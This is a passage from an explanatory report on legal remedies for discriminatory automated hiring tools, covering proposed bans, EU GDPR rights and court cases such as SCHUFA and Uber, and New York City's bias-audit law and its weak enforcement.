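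A ban is for cases where notice offers no real choice. An applicant who learns that software will analyse her face can submit to it or lose the chance of the job. The Civil Rights Standards call for bans on tools that rely on personality, facial features, gait, tone of voice or heart rate, on the ground that these carry a high risk of discrimination and have a doubtful link to most jobs. Personality tests are the most contested item, because the professional society of occupational psychologists supports some of them. Scherer answers that even the best-validated personality measures correlate only modestly with performance. California's governor signed a law on 30 September 2026 that limits a similar practice for people already at work, AI surveillance that infers emotions (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026).

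Requiring a human decision is meant to give someone the power to correct mistakes. An explanation may tell an applicant that the parser misread the dates of her last job, but it helps her only if someone can reconsider the application. Another of the new California laws forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information. Scherer supports corroboration only in addition to other protections, because a reviewer may simply follow the software. He cites a case from the journalist Hilke Schellmann in which a company used a tool to screen people out, although the vendor had said publicly that the tool did not make automated decisions.

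The last remedy, approval before use, addresses the problem that published figures often arrive after the tool has already rejected people. Under the Civil Rights Standards, an independent auditor would test a tool before an employer could use it. If the auditor found a proxy for a protected characteristic, an adverse impact or a barrier to disabled people, the employer could use the tool only if it was valid and the least discriminatory method available. Like New York City's law, this is a conditional ban, but it sets a standard that the tool can fail. It also makes the employer justify the tool at the start, whereas in a lawsuit the rejected applicant must first produce evidence of harm.

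Legislators have been slow to adopt the stricter ideas. Of the 12 bills and laws that Scherer compared, three targeted high-risk techniques and only one explicitly required employers to use the least discriminatory method.

### Objections to bans and duties

Critics object that bans need definitions, which new technology and clever lawyers can soon get around. Dubal sees this risk in the rules she likes best. The Platform Work Directive forbids platforms from processing data about workers' emotional state, but it may still allow them to sort workers into groups and process the grouped data. She also expects some firms to deny that they are platforms. The Civil Rights Standards would let a regulator add new techniques to the banned list, which helps only if the regulator keeps the list current.

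Liability for results largely avoids this problem, because it applies regardless of how the employer produced the disparity. But it depends on a list of protected groups, and *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that algorithms can differentiate between people in new ways that existing discrimination law may not cover.

Disclosure laws need definitions too, and Scherer partly blames the failure of New York City's law on a narrow one. But an overbroad ban can do more harm than an overbroad disclosure rule, because it can remove a useful tool, while the disclosure rule only makes employers send some pointless notices.

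That cost would be greatest if the banned tool was fairer than the recruiters who replaced it. The evidence is mixed. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) cites research in which algorithmic recommendations led employers to better or less conventional candidates, and other research in which people who saw such recommendations discriminated more than people deciding alone. Human decisions can also be harder to investigate. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes a hypothetical committee that votes on 300 candidates for promotion and rejects all 25 who are over 40. If the employer says it was only maximising profit, the rejected candidates have to show that a less discriminatory method would have served that aim as well, but they cannot observe how the committee reached its decisions.

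This objection applies mainly to rules that cover only software, since an employer can avoid them by going back to an unexamined human process. Title VII covers both automated and human selection procedures, as would the Civil Rights Standards, but none of the bills in Scherer's survey covered procedures that involve no automation.

Enforcement is also difficult, as Parviainen pointed out, but some bans take less information to enforce than others. To enforce a ban on analysing faces, a regulator may need to know only what the product does, which the vendor's advertising might reveal. Proving a discriminatory result takes data on who applied and who advanced, which the employer holds. Employers may also keep their methods secret on purpose. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes two routine excuses, trade secrecy and the fear that people such as job candidates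 will "game the system". The same researchers had argued earlier that candidates have limited power to do so, even when a system is fully transparent. For disclosure laws, Scherer wants either a private right to sue or a well-funded agency that can compel employers to produce their records and impose substantial penalties. Enforcing a ban on discriminatory results would take much the same powers.

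## What EU data-protection law gives job applicants

An applicant who suspects that a hiring tool discriminates can use the GDPR's rights to information to ask how the tool used her data. The GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions may also give her grounds to object. It is less certain that the information will lead to a new decision or compensation.

### What a rejected applicant can ask for

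Suppose the retail chain advertises its branch-manager job in an EU country and receives 500 applications. A vendor's tool ranks them, the chain interviews the top 30, and a woman ranked 210th receives a rejection email.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives job applicants some rights before any rejection. When an employer collects data from an applicant, Article 13 requires it to tell her about any solely automated decision-making, give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences for her. Article 14 sets the same duty for data that the employer gets elsewhere, such as from her profile on a professional network. After a rejection, Article 15 lets her request a copy of her personal data and the same information about the logic. The employer has a month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex, so it may fill the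 job before she gets an answer.

Article 22 restricts the decision itself. It gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. An employer may still decide by software alone if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant,
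- EU or national law authorises the decision and sets safeguards, or
- the applicant has given explicit consent.

An employer with 50,000 applications might argue that software is necessary because nobody could read them all, but a chain with 500 would find that harder to show. Consent is also doubtful in hiring, since an applicant who refuses may lose the chance of the job. According to *Data Laws at Work*, EU legislators similarly recognised in the Platform Work Directive that app workers cannot be assumed to consent freely to the use of their data.

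If the chain relies on consent or contractual necessity, it must at least let the applicant give her side, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. But Article 22 does not oblige that person to reach a different result, or the chain to keep the job open. Other GDPR rights apply whether or not a person made the decision. She can have wrong data corrected, which would help if the parser misread the dates of her last job. She can also sue for compensation if a breach of the GDPR harmed her.

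### When a ranking counts as the decision

The chain may reply that Article 22 does not apply, because the tool only ranked applicants and the recruiter made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, rejected a similar argument about credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Lawyers usually call this the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency involved.

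A lender turned down a woman after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. On that view, she could not have got an explanation from anyone, because a lender generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

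The CJEU found that all three conditions in Article 22 were met. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability about someone. Nobody disputed that the calculation was solely automated. The effect was significant because banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The court concluded that a score is itself a solely automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it. It added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if the person affected never objects.

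In the branch-manager example, the chain never opens the applications ranked below 30th, so the ranking determines the outcome for the other 470 applicants, much as the credit score determined the outcome of loan applications. If the recruiter read every application and regularly interviewed people the tool had ranked low, the ranking would be only one input and Article 22 probably would not apply.

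The same ranking could be a solely automated decision for some applicants and not for others. If a recruiter reads the top 50 files and picks 30, the recruiter rejected the other 20 in the top 50, but software alone rejected the applicant ranked 210th. The CJEU did not say how often an employer must depart from a ranking before the employer is no longer drawing strongly on it. An applicant would also struggle to prove how the recruiter used the list, since only the employer knows which files the recruiter opened.

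The ruling's effect on vendors depends on their role. SCHUFA compiled scores on its own account and sold them to many customers. A vendor that scores candidates from its own database is in much the same position, so it would need one of the three exceptions and would have to answer access requests itself. If a vendor only processes applications on the chain's instructions, the chain is responsible for the decision and has to get enough information from the vendor to explain it.

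### What an explanation has to contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her as too great a risk. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. Its information also appeared to be wrong, because the score it disclosed indicated very good credit.

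An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR. The Vienna authorities then declined to enforce the ruling, saying the company had already done enough, although it had supplied nothing new. The woman went back to court, where a court-appointed expert said she would need her data, the formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

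The CJEU held that people in her position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in terms the person can understand. Neither sending the formula nor giving a detailed account of every step would satisfy this requirement. The CJEU suggested that a company could explain how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result.

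The chain might tell the woman ranked 210th that the tool used her job history, qualifications and commuting distance. It might add that a two-year career break lowered her score by 12 points out of 100, and that she would have ranked 24th without the break. She could then check whether the chain had recorded the break correctly and ask a person to look at her application again. She might also suspect indirect discrimination, if women take more career breaks than men.

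But the figure of 24th assumes that everyone else's score stays the same. If the chain stopped penalising career breaks, other applicants would also move up, and she might still miss the top 30. She also could not verify the chain's account from her own file. The Vienna expert's list of other people's scores would have helped, but it contains their data.

The CJEU held that a company that wants to withhold other people's data or trade secrets must show the material to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. A vendor therefore cannot defeat an applicant's request just by calling its ranking a secret. However, the applicant may have to start proceedings to get any further, and the regulator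 or judge may see material that she never does. The Austrian woman waited more than five years from her first court victory to the CJEU's ruling, and her case then had to go back to the court in Vienna.

### Why the GDPR is not a discrimination law

The GDPR requires companies to process data lawfully and fairly, and it restricts the use of special category data such as ethnicity and health. Under its preamble, companies should also prevent discriminatory effects based on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The preamble's list omits sex and age, and a preamble guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own. The CJEU gave it some force in SCHUFA by holding that a national law authorising solely automated decisions must require companies to prevent such effects.

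EU data-protection law contains no general ban on unequal results and does not require employers to justify them. The equality directives address those matters. An employer could in principle give proper notice, hold accurate data, answer every access request and have a recruiter review each file, yet use a tool that advances women at half the rate it advances men.

Access requests are also poorly suited to finding indirect discrimination, because they give people only their own data, and indirect discrimination shows up only when groups are compared. Suppose half of the 500 applicants are women, and the tool puts 20 men and 10 women in the top 30. The selection rates are 8% for men and 4% for women, an impact ratio of 0.5. If 50 rejected applicants obtained and pooled their files, the selection rate in that pool would be zero for both sexes. To work out the ratio, they would need to know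 how many men and women applied and how many of each were selected.

If applicants pooled their files and found that the tool consistently took points off for career breaks, they could combine this with public statistics on who takes such breaks to argue that the practice disadvantages women. If a data-protection authority treated unequal results as part of its work, it could compare different groups' results itself, because the GDPR lets it obtain all the personal data and other information it needs for that work.

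Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment when data processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. Such an assessment might uncover a disparity before anyone loses a job. Dubal reports that firms rarely carry out or publish these assessments for systems that manage workers. Some firms may avoid the duty by treating grouped data as no longer personal. There is also no guidance that settles what an adequate assessment must contain.

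Article 88 of the GDPR lets each EU country adopt more specific rules for data used in employment, including recruitment, which could give applicants stronger protection. According to Dubal, the result is a patchwork of national laws that mostly keep the GDPR's general approach of balancing the employer's interest in monitoring against the worker's privacy.

### The Uber and Ola cases

Drivers tested these rights most fully, and some had already learned how useful data could be. James Farrar and another driver, Yaseen Aslam, had sued Uber in Britain to establish that they were not self-employed. Uber said Farrar had worked 91 hours in one week and refused 60% of the trips it offered, and argued that this showed his independence. Farrar then found a document Uber had given him when he joined, which described 1.4 to 1.5 trips an hour as productive. He had completed more than that. He later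 founded Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps drivers request their data.

The organisation and a drivers' union supported three cases in Amsterdam. In the first, a group of drivers wanted Uber to explain how it matched drivers with passengers, set fares and calculated average ratings. In the second, another group challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts for alleged fraud. In the third, drivers asked Ola for their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and the method it used to allocate trips.

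The Amsterdam District Court ruled on all three in March 2021. The Uber drivers lost their claims about automated decisions. In the case about closed accounts, Uber said that software only flagged suspicious activity and that two employees from a specialist team had to agree before the company closed an account. The court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, according to the law firm De Clercq.

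The drivers did better against Ola. Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, reports that the court found their request for all their personal data too general. But the court ordered Ola to give them access to the information behind their fraud score and earning profile. Ola also had to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. The Dutch legal scholars van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a court in the Netherlands had recognised a right to such an explanation.

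A month later, in a separate case, the same court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). The court ruled by default judgment, so it did not test Uber's account of how its staff reviewed decisions.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers in the three original cases. It took a stricter view of human involvement, requiring it to be more than symbolic. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that Uber's review of the closed accounts failed this test. The two courts reached opposite conclusions about much the same procedure. An employer whose recruiter approves a ranking could face the same uncertainty.

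In the Ola case, the appeal court asked whether the fraud score itself was solely automated, not only whether the decision that followed from it was. The CJEU took a similar approach in SCHUFA eight months later. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, explains that the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. The court rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold everything, because the companies could protect them by giving partial information.

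Metikoš calls the result a partial victory. The appeal court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, although the Austrian data-protection authority had applied it more widely in 2020. Under this limit, if a recruiter makes the final choice after genuinely considering a tool's score, the applicant may have no right to learn how the tool worked, even if the score was crucial.

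### What the drivers received

Ola explained how it allocated trips by listing the data it used, including cancellation history, distance from the customer, the car's fuel type and maintenance record, and the driver's fraud score. The list began with "such as", so drivers could not tell whether it was complete, and Ola did not say how much weight each item carried. Drivers could not work out from the list how to get better trips or whether Ola had treated them correctly. An explanation like this would probably fall short of the standard the CJEU set in 2025, because it does not show how Ola used any particular driver's data.

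In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the appeal ruling on two dismissed drivers, one from Portugal and one from the UK. Eurofound reports that the court ordered Uber to pay drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. According to Dubal, the drivers who had asked about pay and trip allocation were still waiting for a proper answer in early 2025.

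Worker Info Exchange did help some drivers get their work back through data requests. But the companies' rules had changed in the three years between the first claims and the appeal ruling, so even a full answer might have described a system no longer in use. Dubal thinks the rulings did little for the drivers' pay or job security, but that they are useful as proof of how closely the companies control their drivers, which can support claims to employment rights and help unions organise.

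### From a data request to a fine

French drivers took a different route, and their case supports a more favourable view of the GDPR. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling) reports that the digital-rights group PersonalData.io helped them seek data about the automated decisions affecting their work. In 2020, a French human rights organisation then complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch regulator took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

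The complaint led to three fines against Uber, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The first was €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and the second was €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824.99 million for making solely automated decisions and for not telling drivers enough about those decisions. The regulator found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud or for low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low.

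*Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's data-protection authorities, states that Uber has stopped the violations. In this case, requests for information helped a regulator enforce a prohibition, which is a better outcome than the Amsterdam drivers achieved by seeking explanations for their own use.

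Uber has appealed, and told Reuters that it never automated permanent removals and that the fine is disproportionate. It said it removed 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine came six years after the complaint. It does not compensate the drivers, so PersonalData.io is preparing a class action. The incidents date from 2022 or earlier, so the fine cannot have ended them, though the investigation or the lawsuits may have.

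Such enforcement is also rare. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites figures showing that the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023. A large fine may still deter other companies, but an applicant who complains about an employer's ranking has little reason to expect a fine.

Rejected applicants are not organised as the drivers are, and each may deal with dozens of employers for only a few weeks at a time. The legal question would be easier for applicants whose rejection no person ever looked at, because that resembles the automated removals in the French complaint. It would be harder for applicants whom a recruiter passed over when choosing from a shortlist.

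### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus package, proposed in November 2025, would loosen several of these rules. It would change Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a list of conditions under which companies may make solely automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights organisations, opposes the change.

The proposal would also resolve the dispute over necessity in employers' favour, by letting a company treat a solely automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, the chain with 500 applications would struggle to explain why its recruiter could not read them. Under the proposal it would not have to explain this, but it would still have to offer applicants human intervention and a chance to contest the result. PPC Land observes that the analysis in the Uber case would have been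 different if this text had been law at the time.

The GDPR already lets companies refuse access requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, or charge a fee for them. Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's summary, explains that the Commission would also apply this rule to people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. An employer might use that wording against an applicant who wants evidence for a discrimination claim. The proposal would also relax some duties to give notice, but not for high-risk activities such as profiling, so employers that score applicants would gain little from this change.

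National governments have resisted the change to Article 22. The Council of the EU, where they negotiate legislation, circulated a first compromise text in February 2026 and discussed a further version in April. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of the first text no longer contained the change. Negotiators handled the package's AI Act amendments separately and provisionally agreed on them in May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The GDPR amendments were still a proposal in late August 2026, so the existing Article 22 appears to remain the law as of December. The Commission's version looks unlikely to become law unless Parliament or the Commission gets it restored in negotiations.

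### What would settle the question

The drivers' cases involve a few determined claimants, so they cannot show how often information helps. Many job applicants may never use their rights at all. In a survey that PPC Land attributes to the Dutch regulator, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a person to step in when software makes a decision about them.

A better test would follow rejected applicants at many employers. Researchers could tell a random half of them about their GDPR rights and give them a ready-made request to send. The researchers could then count how many people in each half got data corrected, had a person reconsider their application, reached an interview or received compensation. The study would have to be large, because if one in 20 rejected applicants sent a request, the chain's 470 rejections would produce only about 23 requests.

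Researchers would also need access to the tools to check whether employers' explanations were true, since the Austrian credit case suggests that some would not be. They would need selection rates by sex, ethnicity, age and disability from before and after the requests, because employers might reconsider the people who complain and leave the tool unchanged. A few applicants would then gain, but the disparity would remain.

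If applicants who received full and accurate explanations still had no success, that would strongly support Dubal's view that the law should restrict the tools themselves. If they succeeded but other applicants got no proper answer, it would be better to enforce applicants' existing rights more strictly.

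## New York City's bias audit law and how far employers comply

Job applicants must ask for much of what the GDPR entitles them to. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish audit results and notify applicants whether or not anyone asks, so it more directly tests whether employers disclose when required to. Early searches found few employers that did. But each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, so it is hard to know how many of the others are breaking the law.

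### Which tools the law covers

The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and it took effect on 1 January 2023. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, did not finish the detailed rules until April 2023. It began enforcing the law on 5 July.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output such as a score, classification or recommendation. The law covers a tool only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" when screening applicants for a job or employees for promotion.

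The department's rules limit the law to techniques in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs and their weights. As Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work*, this excludes a model whose weights someone set by hand, even if they did so to discriminate. For example, the law would not require an audit of a manager's formula that deducts ten points for a career break. The rules also exclude software that only converts or transcribes text, such as a program that turns a PDF CV into plain text.

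Only people who have applied for a specific job count as candidates. An employer can therefore use unaudited software to search a bank of CVs or invite people to apply, so the law does not cover exclusion that happens before anyone applies. For the law to apply, the job must normally be based at a city office, at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. Employers have to notify only applicants who live in the city, so someone who lives in New Jersey and applies for a job in Manhattan may not be notified.

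### "Substantially assist or replace"

The last part of the definition depends on how an employer uses a tool, not on what the tool does. In September 2022 the department proposed that a tool would "substantially assist or replace" a decision if the employer did any of the following:

- relied solely on the tool's output,
- gave the output more weight than any other criterion, or
- used the output to overrule or modify conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

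In December 2022 the department deleted "or modify" from its September draft, and the final rules kept the deletion. Suppose the retail chain's recruiter has decided to interview a woman for the branch-manager job, then sees her low score and puts her on a reserve list instead. The September draft would have covered this use of the tool, but the final rules may not, because the score arguably modified the recruiter's conclusion without overruling it.

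The rule on weight is also narrow. If a score and an interview each count for half of a decision, the score does not have more weight than any other criterion. In ordinary English, though, a score that determines half of a decision surely substantially assists it.

Parts of the rule-making favoured employers, but it also extended the rules to more kinds of software. The first draft covered a model only if its developer had refined it by cross-validation, which checks a model on data held back from its training, or by using separate training and testing data. The final rules dropped that condition.

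To study the lobbying over these rules, Groves and colleagues analysed the 46 public comments on the December draft and interviewed 17 experts and practitioners in the new auditing business. Vendors and hiring platforms generally complained that the law was too broad and onerous, and one platform wanted an internal team to replace the independent auditor. Civil society groups often asked the department to remove the "substantially assist" test because they feared it would allow evasion, while industry wanted to keep it. Labour unions were barely represented.

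Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted told the researchers that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Some of the researchers had submitted comments, so they were not neutral observers. The successive drafts show that the department narrowed the test, but not that lobbying was the reason. The department explained that it wanted the definition to have "greater focus". It could not have removed the disputed words, because the Council had put them in the statute, but it could have interpreted them more broadly.

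In the branch-manager example, the law probably applies because the chain relies solely on the ranking to reject everyone below 30th. The city's guidance confirms that the law covers screening at any stage. But the chain might say that its recruiter weighs each score against other information and conclude that it is exempt, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that conclusion.

### What a covered employer must do

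In the yearly bias audit, the auditor calculates selection rates if the tool selects people or sorts them into categories. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates a "scoring rate", which is the share of each demographic group that scores above the overall median. The auditor then works out impact ratios from these rates, including ratios for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Asian women.

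Auditors must not have helped develop the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but they need no licence or approval. The law imposes no duties on vendors, but a vendor may commission an audit, and several employers can share it if each has contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website before using the tool and keep it there for six months after the last use. The summary includes the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and the rates and impact ratios. The employer does not have to send a copy to the city, and the city keeps no public register.

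Employers must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days before using a tool to assess them, that they will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will use. A general notice on the employer's website is enough. Once it has been up for ten business days, the employer can use the tool for every later vacancy. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but under the rules employers do not have to provide one. An applicant can also ask in writing what type of data the tool uses, where the data came from and how long the employer keeps it, but this law gives her no right to learn her score or why she was rejected.

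An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, although the text is unclear on whether violations are counted by tool, by applicant or by job posting.

None of these penalties depends on the audit's results. In one of the city's examples of an acceptable audit, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so the figure could be due to chance, but an employer would face no penalty under Local Law 144 for the same ratio among thousands of applicants.

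### What 155 student investigators found

Wright and colleagues tested the law in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audit reports and notices as a job seeker would. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers checked everything the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

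| Employers searched | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs in the city at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. These figures may overstate how common publication was, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers they already knew had posted audits. But the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers emailed afterwards. Most of the employers had recruited Cornell graduates or offered sought-after internships, so shops, restaurants and warehouses may behave differently. Some employers may also have published since the search, which took place when algorithm auditing was a very young industry.

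The documents that existed were hard to find. On average, the students clicked through 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit report. Employers put notices and reports in website footers, drop-down menus and lists of frequently asked questions, often among privacy policies and diversity statements. Only 31% of the documents that students recorded as possible audit reports were audit reports. In some of the supposed notices, companies stated that they did not use automated tools, or did not rely on them alone. The law can still apply to an employer that does not rely on them alone.

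### Why silence proves nothing

Wright and colleagues describe these results as "null compliance", meaning a lack of evidence that an employer has complied when nobody outside the company can tell whether the law applies to it. They reject reading the results as 95% non-compliance because an employer that publishes nothing may have nothing to publish.

They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and the employer's legal position is different in each.

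| Possible reason | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses a tool but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that its tool is exempt | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but has not yet got an audit | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to post it | Yes, if it is still using the tool |
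| It sends notices by email or post | No, but it must still post the audit summary |
| It has posted the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, because the rules require a "clear and conspicuous" place |

The compliance rate therefore depends on how many employers use a covered tool, which nobody knows. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. If only those 14 used a covered tool, the compliance rate was 100%. If half of the 267 used one, it was about 10%. Surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread, but they do not show how much weight employers give to its output, and whether the law covers a tool depends on that weight.

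Employers' replies to the researchers' emails show how they used this freedom. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may have been right. One company had posted a bias audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Another told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply with the law.

Wright and colleagues see that last response as a sign that the law can make employers reconsider whether they need a tool, though it may only have sent applicants back to unaudited human screening.

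### Reasons to keep an audit private

Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published, and only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down a published audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It did not answer the researchers' questions, and it may have stopped using the tool.

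Employers have an obvious reason to hide bad results, because publishing a low ratio gives potential claimants evidence, while the risk in staying silent is a city fine. If an employer faced the theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year but thought it had a 1% chance of being caught, its expected penalty would be $5,475, which is small compared with the cost of defending a discrimination lawsuit. The available evidence doesn't prove that employers do hide bad results, since the auditors were describing their own clients from memory and the published sample is small.

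The prohibition on discrimination therefore makes this disclosure rule harder to enforce. A safe harbour protecting employers from being sued over the figures they publish would reduce the conflict, but it would also deprive rejected applicants of some of the most useful evidence the law produces.

Auditors had trouble even with clients who wanted to comply. Many clients first asked whether the law applied to them and whether an audit was worth the money. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor often holds the data, and some auditors could not get it because of non-disclosure agreements. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and said the firm had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what it needed.

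The rules on independence were also open to interpretation. Some employers asked another department of the same company to do the audit, reasoning that it was independent. Some auditors also sold advice to the clients they audited, while others thought an auditor should never give advice. These practices affect how far anyone can trust the published figures, which Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Auditing the Audits*.

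Interviewees saw some benefits. One said the audits had prompted clients to write down how their systems worked and given other staff a say in how the company used AI. Vendors published audits voluntarily, presumably to attract customers. Benefits like these would not show up in a count of audits on employers' websites, so a low publication rate does not mean the law had no effect.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

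In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints. It received only two in two years, according to a business blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The auditors made 12 test calls to the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and only three were routed correctly, the same post reports. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

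Better call handling would have solved only part of the problem. New York City asks complainants for the tool's name and type, details of the job and an explanation of the suspected violation. An applicant whose employer has told her nothing does not know that a tool exists, so she cannot name it. The people best placed to complain are therefore those whose employers have at least partly complied with the law.

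In its one broader check, the department reviewed 32 companies and found a single problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which was available to give technical advice.

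These were only potential violations, and they came from an unusual group of employers. All 32 companies had published bias audits, and the department had found them through lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The check therefore compared how carefully two public bodies read published audits, and it could not show how many employers without published audits were using covered tools illegally.

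According to Timko and Schmidt, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is true but carries little weight, because the department received two complaints and examined only employers that had already published, so it would not have found such evidence. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better tracking, closer review of bias audits and more use of technical experts. But it declined to research why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, and it would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

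Sources disagree on whether the department can look for violations on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no proactive powers of investigation, but the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement is allowed. The statute lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations but does not describe any power to inspect employers. The department's commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, though the alert discusses this power mainly in connection with consumer protection.

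### Changes in 2026

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran the consumer protection bureau of the US Federal Trade Commission, where he was known for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff, and that a new research and analytics division will help it pursue complex investigations that rely on data. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) described Levine's strategy for AI as emphasising the enforcement of existing laws.

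That could include Local Law 144, but much of the department's recent activity concerns consumer issues such as personalised prices, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. More staff would also remove the department's stated reason for waiting for complaints, but it would still have to reverse its decision not to look for violations on its own.

The duties themselves appear unchanged. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described a yearly audit, a published summary and a notice to candidates. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools, including automated employment decision tools, affect employees. If the study measures how many employers use such tools and how much weight they give to the output, it could supply the missing data needed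 to interpret null compliance.

### A weak law or a weak approach?

New York's experience could mean that employers will withhold damaging information about their hiring tools no matter what the law requires. It could also mean that this particular law was too easy to avoid and too rarely enforced.

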